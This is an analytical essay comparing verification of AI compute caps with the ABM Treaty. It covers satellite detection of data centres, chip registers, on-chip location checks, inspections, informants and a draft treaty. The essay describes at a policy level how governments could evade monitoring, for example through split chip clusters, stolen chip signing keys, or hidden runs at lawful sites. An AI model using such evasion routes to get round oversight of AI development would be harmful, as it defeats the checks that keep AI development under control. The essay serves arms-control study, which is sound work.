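A substation shows how much electricity a site could draw, which may be far more than it uses. Epoch notes that substations in China often stand inside plain rectangular buildings. Utility records would be more informative, since a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night. But the suspected government would usually control those records, and other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same pattern of use. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with an average capacity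 of about 75 megawatts.

Cooling is the best outward measure of a data centre's size, because almost all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One estimate put the cooling capacity of one of Google's buildings in Omaha at 210.5 megawatts, based on a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

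Cooling equipment can also reveal a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre would have an array of towers or large chillers on a small building, which is odd enough to attract attention. A one-megawatt centre could use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel.

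Sharp images sometimes show whether the equipment is running. Epoch AI judged that one building at Horinger was operational partly from the coloured streaks that moving fans left in an image from August 2026. But chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Nobody can tell which they are doing, or what kind of model they are training, from the temperature of a roof or the number of spinning fans.

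### Purchases of chips

A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and even before the chips reach a building, outsiders can estimate how many these companies sell and to whom. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs and production data to estimate which countries have the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to small or unknown owners. They expect that analysts could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million untraced. That is still about sixty times as many as the 10²⁶ run would need.

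Sales records can show that a buyer has enough chips for a forbidden run, but not where the chips are. Satellite photographs can reveal a building with enough cooling for 16,000 chips, though analysts cannot tell from them who owns the chips or whether they are AI chips. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together, because a large purchase with no matching data centre gives analysts a reason to look for one. Orders for transformers and chillers might help in the same way, but ordinary data centres and factories buy those too.

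### How well can outsiders find and measure data centres?

Epoch AI's database is the best public test of what remote surveillance would see. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier the figure had been 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database's 96 sites have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 megawatts each. The site in the worked example would have about an eighth of that average.

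The measurements are fairly accurate. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it could check its cooling model against other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it to fit some of the same data.

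Mistakes can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model does not cover them. Analysts disagree even about the biggest sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch found that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

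Estimates of computing capacity are less reliable than estimates of power. When Epoch does not know which chips a building contains, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases, which it cannot do if the owner is unknown. Based on the efficiencies in the table above, a secret 19-megawatt site could hold between 9,000 and 43,000 H100-equivalents, a range wide enough that it might be unclear whether the site breaks the cap.

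The coverage figure is also weak evidence about secret sites. Epoch may have missed half the world's capacity partly because it started with the United States and with the largest sites, so a determined government could find a larger share. But Epoch usually starts with information that a covert programme would not provide. Its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county, saw a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. American analysts had recognised the Krasnoyarsk radar in much the same way, by its similarity to the radar at Pechora, but they had no news report to narrow their search of Siberia.

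### What are the chances of finding a hidden site?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much remote surveillance would see of a covert AI programme, or how soon. The most useful evidence in Koopmanschap and Barten's study comes from Joshua Clymer's computer program for finding data centres in satellite pictures. In Clymer's sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that size, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it cannot show exactly where detection begins to fail.

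Still, detection could plausibly become difficult at 10 megawatts, because the unusual cooling equipment disappears at roughly that size. In the worked example, the 10²⁶-operation run needs more than 10 megawatts with H100s, and the run with a third of the operations needs less. One year of better algorithms could therefore shrink a covert programme from a size that the detection program reliably found to one that it missed.

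A high detection rate would not be enough. Suppose a program checks a million buildings, one of which is a secret data centre. If it flags that site but also wrongly flags one in a hundred ordinary buildings, analysts have about 10,000 false alarms to sort through. Searching for smaller sites would produce more false alarms, because they resemble many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of customers draw as much electricity as the smallest of these.

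All these results concern data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site in the worked example falls near the bottom of that range. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the public evidence shows. That is very likely, since agencies can combine images with intercepted communications, but it's impossible to say how much this improves the odds of detection.

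The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks that the United States and China, working together, could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. This estimate assumes that investigators can use the records of chip makers such as Nvidia, so it isn't a forecast of what satellites could do. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for many runs of 10²⁶ operations if one party held them all. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* notes "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects.

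A covert programme could also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. They expect an agreement to encourage this, because a developer hiding its work would have more reason to accept the loss of efficiency. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to trying to find secret data centres.

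### The lawful data centre

The Soviet government falsely described the Krasnoyarsk radar as a lawful space-tracking station. The owner of a lawful civilian data centre could similarly use it for a forbidden training run. The owner could say that the chips were answering customers' questions or simulating the weather, and that might be true of most of them.

A country with large data centres would have little reason to build a secret one, since a small part of an existing site would be enough for a covert programme. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest in the world and says that Horinger has 7 per cent as much computing capacity. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The table applies the worked example to Epoch's five largest sites and to Omaha and Horinger, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

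| Site | H100-equivalents | Share of the site needed for a 90-day run | Time needed with the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 1,200,000 | 1.4% | 30 hours |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.6% | 34 hours |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 818,000 | 2.0% | 43 hours |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 769,000 | 2.1% | 46 hours |
| Google, Pryor (North) | 637,000 | 2.6% | 55 hours |
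| Google, Omaha | 199,000 | 8% | 7 days |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 20% | 18 days |

These times are optimistic, because it is hard to keep a million chips working efficiently on one model. But even a run that took five times as long would finish in about a week at Colossus 2. A slower run, lasting 90 days on 1.4 per cent of the chips, would use less power than the margin of error in Epoch's estimates. At Horinger that run would take up a fifth of the site, which is also within the stated error.

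American analysts rejected the space-tracking claim because the radar was badly placed for tracking spacecraft and pointed straight at the gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. The outside of a data centre, by contrast, provides no evidence against its owner's account of what it is for, because the same building, power supply and cooling serve for training a model and for running one. Outsiders may not know who is using the chips either. Epoch lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative".

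A cap on training compute would also be harder to check than the ABM Treaty's rule on radars. The treaty banned early-warning radars from the interior of each country, so the United States could prove a violation without settling whether the radar would ever direct interceptors. A compute cap applies to how chips are used. A rule that analysts could check from images would have to limit something else, such as the size of a data centre, and would restrict much work that the cap allows.

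For similar reasons, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite pictures only as a supplement to stronger methods. They divide the search for undeclared computing into accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that there are no hidden ones. Satellites can help find hidden data centres, but to account for what the known ones do, a verifier would need access to the chips, their records or the people who work with them.

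### How much warning would there be?

New data centres are built much faster than the radar was. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the giant sites that Epoch tracks. The following comparison uses these figures and adds 90 days for training. The discovery time for the new data centre is only an assumption.

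| Violation | Time to complete | Time before discovery | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 6–7 years | about 2 years | 4–5 years |
| New data centre, then a 90-day run | 21–33 months | 12 months (assumed) | 9–21 months |
| 90-day run on chips already installed | 3 months | unknown; nothing new to see | 3 months at most |
| Run using all of Horinger | 18 days | unknown; nothing new to see | 18 days at most |

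If analysts took two years to find the new data centre, as they did with the radar, they would have nine months' warning at best, and a fast builder would already have finished. If they recognised the site only when the cooling equipment appeared, they might have little more warning than the length of the training run. The figures in the last two rows are upper limits, which apply only if someone discovers the violation on its first day. Without an informant or access to the site, it might go undetected.

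A violator may not gain a real advantage as soon as a training run ends. It still has to test the model and put it to use, and running many copies takes a lot of chips, which may be easier to notice. But while demolishing a radar makes it useless, a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so a government that discovered the run a month too late could not be sure of undoing it.

Six years of argument, like those that followed the discovery of the radar, would also be too long for dealing with a covert AI programme. The Standing Consultative Commission normally met twice a year, and two consecutive 90-day training runs could finish between one session and the next.

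### Gains that need no construction

Better algorithms, which satellites cannot see, would shorten the warning further. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the worked example would need about 2,000 chips after two years and 720 after three, instead of 16,200. Each of these smaller runs would use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so an agreement that kept its cap at that level would no longer forbid them, although the resulting models would be just as capable. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the cap would therefore have to fall over time. As it fell, runs at smaller and less visible sites could break it.

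Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such advances are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. None of these needs a new building, substation or cooling tower. The ideas also leak easily, so a covert programme could benefit from other developers' discoveries.

The ABM Treaty's negotiators could rely on a physical limit, because a radar that finds warheads thousands of kilometres away needs great power and a large antenna, however clever its designers are. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the number of chips that a dangerous AI model requires.

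## What would have to be counted, declared or inspected as well?

Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so proposals to limit AI add registers of chips, declared sites, inspectors, monitoring devices and protected informants. Most of these need help from the suspected country, whereas the ABM Treaty was designed to be verified without it. Inspectors could start counting chips soon after governments agreed to let them in, but devices that could check a site's work without exposing its owner's secrets are mostly still research projects.

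The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a detailed example. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²². DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows where the danger begins and because better algorithms keep getting more out of each operation. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

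### Counting chips from the factory

A chip register depends on having few places to start counting. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Under the draft, monitors would follow each AI chip through production, testing and sale until it reached a declared site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified that it had been destroyed, so that owners could not write off working chips as scrap.

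The INF Treaty offers a precedent for monitoring factories, since it allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles leaving a missile plant and X-ray some of them. But judging a chip's abilities from the outside is harder than recognising a missile, and Scher and colleagues leave the detailed methods to a later annex. China is also building its own supply chain, so monitors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

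The main weakness is the stock of chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for six simultaneous runs the size of the previous section's example, which used 16,200 chips for 90 days. Sales records might help investigators find many of the chips already sold, but a register that began with new chips would miss them all.

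Chips could eventually report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres from that server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Several servers in different countries can therefore narrow down where the chip is.

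This works only if the reply comes from that chip. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart say the main danger is theft of that key. A thief could use it to answer from an approved site while the chip worked elsewhere. The draft treaty's notes cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a government trying to cheat in secret.

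### Declared sites and inspectors

The draft requires every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be at a declared site. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups and report their location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available, and would then have to update this information at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

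Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be for checking another country's declarations. The times they give assume that the chips run at half their top speed on average.

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellites and aircraft | Chip sales records | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
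| 10,000 | 28 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | not useful | very useful | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | not useful | very useful | somewhat useful |

The ratings are judgements, and the one for sales records looks too high for small groups, because Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have moved many chips. The times are more informative. A group of 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, could exceed the draft's cap in less than two weeks.

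Inspection is the most ready to use of the methods that need access. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. But inspectors who count chips still learn little about what the chips are computing, and they can count only the chips in buildings the host has declared.

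The draft would let a country request a challenge inspection of an undeclared building it suspects. The host would have to admit the team within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The host could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in a day, but it could stop a training run and delete the files.

The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. That is far too few to search for hidden sites, so inspectors would need a good lead first.

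A more serious problem is that each challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the source of this procedure, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The change may make the treaty easier for the United States and China to accept, but it weakens inspections in the two countries where they matter most.

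### Checking what the chips are doing

To find a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, inspectors would need something like an audit. The owner would list the jobs that its chips had done. The inspectors would check a sample, perhaps by running parts of the jobs again, and then ask whether the remaining computing time was enough for a violation. The largest share that the owner could safely leave unexplained is

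operations in a forbidden run ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time)

At Colossus 2, the largest data centre, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would use 1.4 per cent of the capacity, so an audit would have to account for at least 98.6 per cent of it. Under the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations, the audit would have to account for more than 99.98 per cent. That would be extremely hard, since ordinary faults and idle chips could easily cause a larger gap.

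Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do such an audit. In the first, security features built into the chips record traces of what the chips do. This could give the most precise results, but each government would have to trust that the chipmakers had not put hidden flaws in the design, and owners might have to replace many existing chips.

Another way is to attach a device to the cables between chips. It copies the data passing through and checks whether the data match the declared job. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, and both governments could examine the device before it is installed. The strongest versions would need newly designed hardware around the chips.

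The last uses cruder instruments, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing a site has done in total. Secure computers then repeat parts of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. The two governments need computers that both trust and a way to detect code or data designed to pass the check while hiding other work, which is still an unsolved problem.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a determined government could probably get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also designed the methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, which are much larger than the smallest runs the draft treaty would control.

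In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues still called verification research nascent. Their draft keeps inspectors permanently on site until the technology is ready, and requires owners to switch off any AI chips whose use the inspectors cannot check.

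### People who know

A covert AI programme needs researchers, technicians, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The draft treaty would give them confidential ways to do so, void any contract that forbade it, and promise asylum to them and their families. Baker and colleagues consider informant programmes relatively simple and ready to use because they do not depend on new technology.

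Their main weakness is that they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent, this gives a 92 per cent chance for 50 people but only 23 per cent for five. The real chances are probably lower, because a government would choose people it trusted, could threaten their relatives and could tell most of them very little. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Soviet biological weapons institute without knowing that its work broke a treaty, and a technician who maintains chips may know even less about what the chips are computing.

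Foreign officials could also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Most of that smaller group could be kept track of. But the draft lets a researcher's home government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, which would make it harder for the researcher to report that government.

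The draft relies on interviews and informants especially for its most intrusive rule, a ban on research that would make AI training much more efficient. Without the ban, covert projects would need fewer chips each year, so the register would gradually become less useful. The ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm.

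### What the draft takes from the ABM Treaty

Scher and colleagues openly copy the ABM Treaty's provisions on remote surveillance, including the condition that parties keep to international law and the bans on interference and deliberate concealment. Their draft keeps the term "national technical means", although they note that some governments may no longer use it.

Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft defines national technical means, and its definition includes "cyber" capabilities alongside satellites and signals interception. Read literally, the promise not to interfere could then protect one government's attempts to break into another's computers. The condition about international law might exclude such operations, but governments disagree about what the law says on cyber espionage, so a real treaty would have to settle whether they are protected.

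The draft also omits the ABM Treaty's exemption for a country's existing construction practices. This probably makes little difference, because the solid walls and roof of a normal data centre would already hide the chips.

Scher and colleagues write that national technical means "would not be sufficient for detecting all dangerous violations". Governments may find it hard to see what a rival is doing inside its military sites, for example, and groups of a few hundred chips are too small to spot from above. Scher and colleagues therefore add informants and inspections.

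### Is there an AI version of Article VI(b)?

Article VI(b) worked well because American analysts could see the violation years before the Krasnoyarsk radar was due to start operating. A similar rule for AI would ban something that outsiders can see, that a violator must do long before the full danger arises, and that lawful users can easily avoid.

One option is to ban undeclared data centres above 10 megawatts. Joshua Clymer's detection program found every site above that size in its sample. A lawful owner would only have to declare the building, and an undeclared building would be illegal whatever its chips were used for.

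The warning could be short, however. A 10-megawatt site might hold about 7,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two days and 10²⁶ in about seven months. With the lower cap, nearly all the warning would have to come from the construction work. The larger problem is that a government could declare the site, as the rule requires, and then misuse it, whereas the Soviet Union could not have made the Krasnoyarsk radar legal by announcing its location.

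A limit on the cables between chips would restrict training at declared sites. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but they need to send much less when they answer users' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the wiring instead of judging the owner's intentions.

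How well this works depends on the cap. At half its top speed, a group of 128 H100s would take 25 years to reach 10²⁶ operations but only about three months to reach 10²⁴. Enforcing the draft's cap would require much smaller groups. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, which is one reason the draft would ban that research. Rewiring a site would be invisible to satellites and might take an owner only a short time, so the breach might come only shortly before the danger.

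The closest counterpart to Article VI(b) may be a rule that only monitored factories can make AI chips. An advanced chip factory is large, stays in one place, takes years to build and depends on machines from very few suppliers. An undeclared factory would be illegal whatever its owner planned to do with the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world dismantled its existing chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would be about twice the warning the United States had of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

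Around 20 million advanced AI chips already exist, and the world is not about to dismantle them. A country with a hidden stock would not need an illegal factory. Chips usually last only a few years, so the stock would shrink. But if the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the stock would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year just to stay equally dangerous. A factory rule could therefore provide years of warning only if governments also found most of the existing chips and slowed progress in algorithms.

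None of these rules can do for AI what Article VI(b) did for radars. A ban on large undeclared sites and a rule on factories would together cover most ways of secretly assembling a large new programme. They would not cover forbidden training at a lawful data centre, which can be detected only if inspectors are allowed inside.

### Showing enough without showing too much

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing illegal to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn where it is weak. An agreement is possible only if

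the least access that one side needs ≤ the most access that the other side can safely give

If no level of access meets this condition, the two governments may fail to agree even though both would rather have limits than an arms race. The United States faced a form of this problem in the INF talks, over whether inspectors could search wherever they liked.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that the trade-off is worst when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors then need a closer look. That look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is built deeply into a country's economy and armed forces.

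The Krasnoyarsk radar was a fairly easy case to verify, because outsiders could see the violation and the station was separate from the rest of the Soviet economy. Even the American visitors of 1987 apparently saw no important secrets there. AI chips are a hard case on both counts. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or process data for an intelligence agency. An inspector who examined the computations closely enough to tell these uses apart could learn how to build the model.

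Recent work by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an idea of what this looks like in practice. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

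METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

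That reason is plausible, and it makes the problem harder. A detailed explanation of why a company is progressing quickly also tells others how to do the same, so the company has most reason to withhold the evidence that would best persuade a sceptical reader.

The access was still worth having, because it gave outsiders information they could not have got by counting cooling towers. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had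 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The arrangement has limits as a model for treaty inspection. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR was not checking whether the company had broken an agreement or hidden a data centre. A reader who trusts METR can accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. But the Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American group's word about an American company, and the US government would be just as doubtful of a Chinese group's word about a Chinese company.

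METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A treaty could give inspectors the same right, so that they could at least report that a host had withheld something relevant. Soviet officials answering questions about the Krasnoyarsk radar never had to reveal what they had left out.

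The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to ease the trade-off. A secure computer could examine a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the company had described the job correctly, so they would not need to see the code themselves. This is the best reason to fund the devices, since on-site inspectors can already count chips but cannot examine secret work without learning secrets.

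### Who would judge, and what would follow?

The Standing Consultative Commission discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar for years and had no way to settle the dispute. Under the draft AI treaty, a country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the matter would go to the Executive Council, which could ask the treaty's technical staff to investigate.

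A five-day deadline for explanations helps only if the explanations are honest. The Soviet General Staff had prepared its space-tracking story in advance, so the deadline would have produced the same false answer sooner. The draft does improve on the old commission by giving both governments all the information that the technical staff collect, so their experts would at least be arguing about the same inspection reports.

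The draft's council acts by consensus, so its final decision has the same weakness as the old commission's. If the United States accused China, China would have to agree before the council could find a violation or call for sanctions. The procedure might work well against a smaller country, but it would probably deadlock against either of the two strongest AI powers. Appealing to the United Nations Security Council would not help, because both powers have a veto there too.

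Scher and colleagues seem to expect this, since they would let any party with "credible evidence" of a dangerous violation act on its own without waiting for a ruling. It would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes or visa bans first, but could go on to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre as a last resort. The other parties promise not to treat proper action of this kind as aggression. The council would review the action, but if the United States or China had taken it, that country could block any finding against itself.

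Listing the responses in advance is a reasonable answer to Fred Iklé's worry about what happens after detection, since the Pentagon had no good response ready in 1988. But the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, because a government whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to accept that the treaty allowed the attack, especially if it thought the accusation was wrong.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries from seeking dominance through AI, even without a treaty. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one country tried to gain dominance, its rivals would disable the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Each country would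 know this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This would avoid the deadlock, since nobody would have to agree that a violation had occurred, but it would still depend on detection. To sabotage a rival's project in time, a government would have to know that the project existed, where its chips were and roughly how far it had got.

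David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal did not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Governments would need clearer and earlier red lines, because AI could improve too quickly for them to react once a project was close to success. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under the proposal a government would have to strike first, at a project that might not yet have harmed anyone, on evidence that could be wrong.

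The Pentagon's mistaken claim in 1985 that Soviet lasers could attack satellites shows how that could happen. The mistake mattered less because the United States did not bomb the site. Sabotage is most dangerous when evidence is thin, so a government that relied on sabotage would need declarations and inspections as much as one that relied on a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

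The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks but have not announced any talks on verification. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements in which the two governments say the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

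According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let the United States and China promptly warn each other of serious incidents, and that the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

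A channel of this kind is useful when a government wants to report an accident. It is much less useful when one government suspects the other of lying, because the accused can deny the charge, as Soviet diplomats did for six years. Scher and colleagues include hotlines and exchanges of information among the first steps towards their treaty. In later steps, the two countries would tell each other the location and size of their data centres, and then test ways of checking how the chips are used. Neither government has publicly agreed to any of these later steps.
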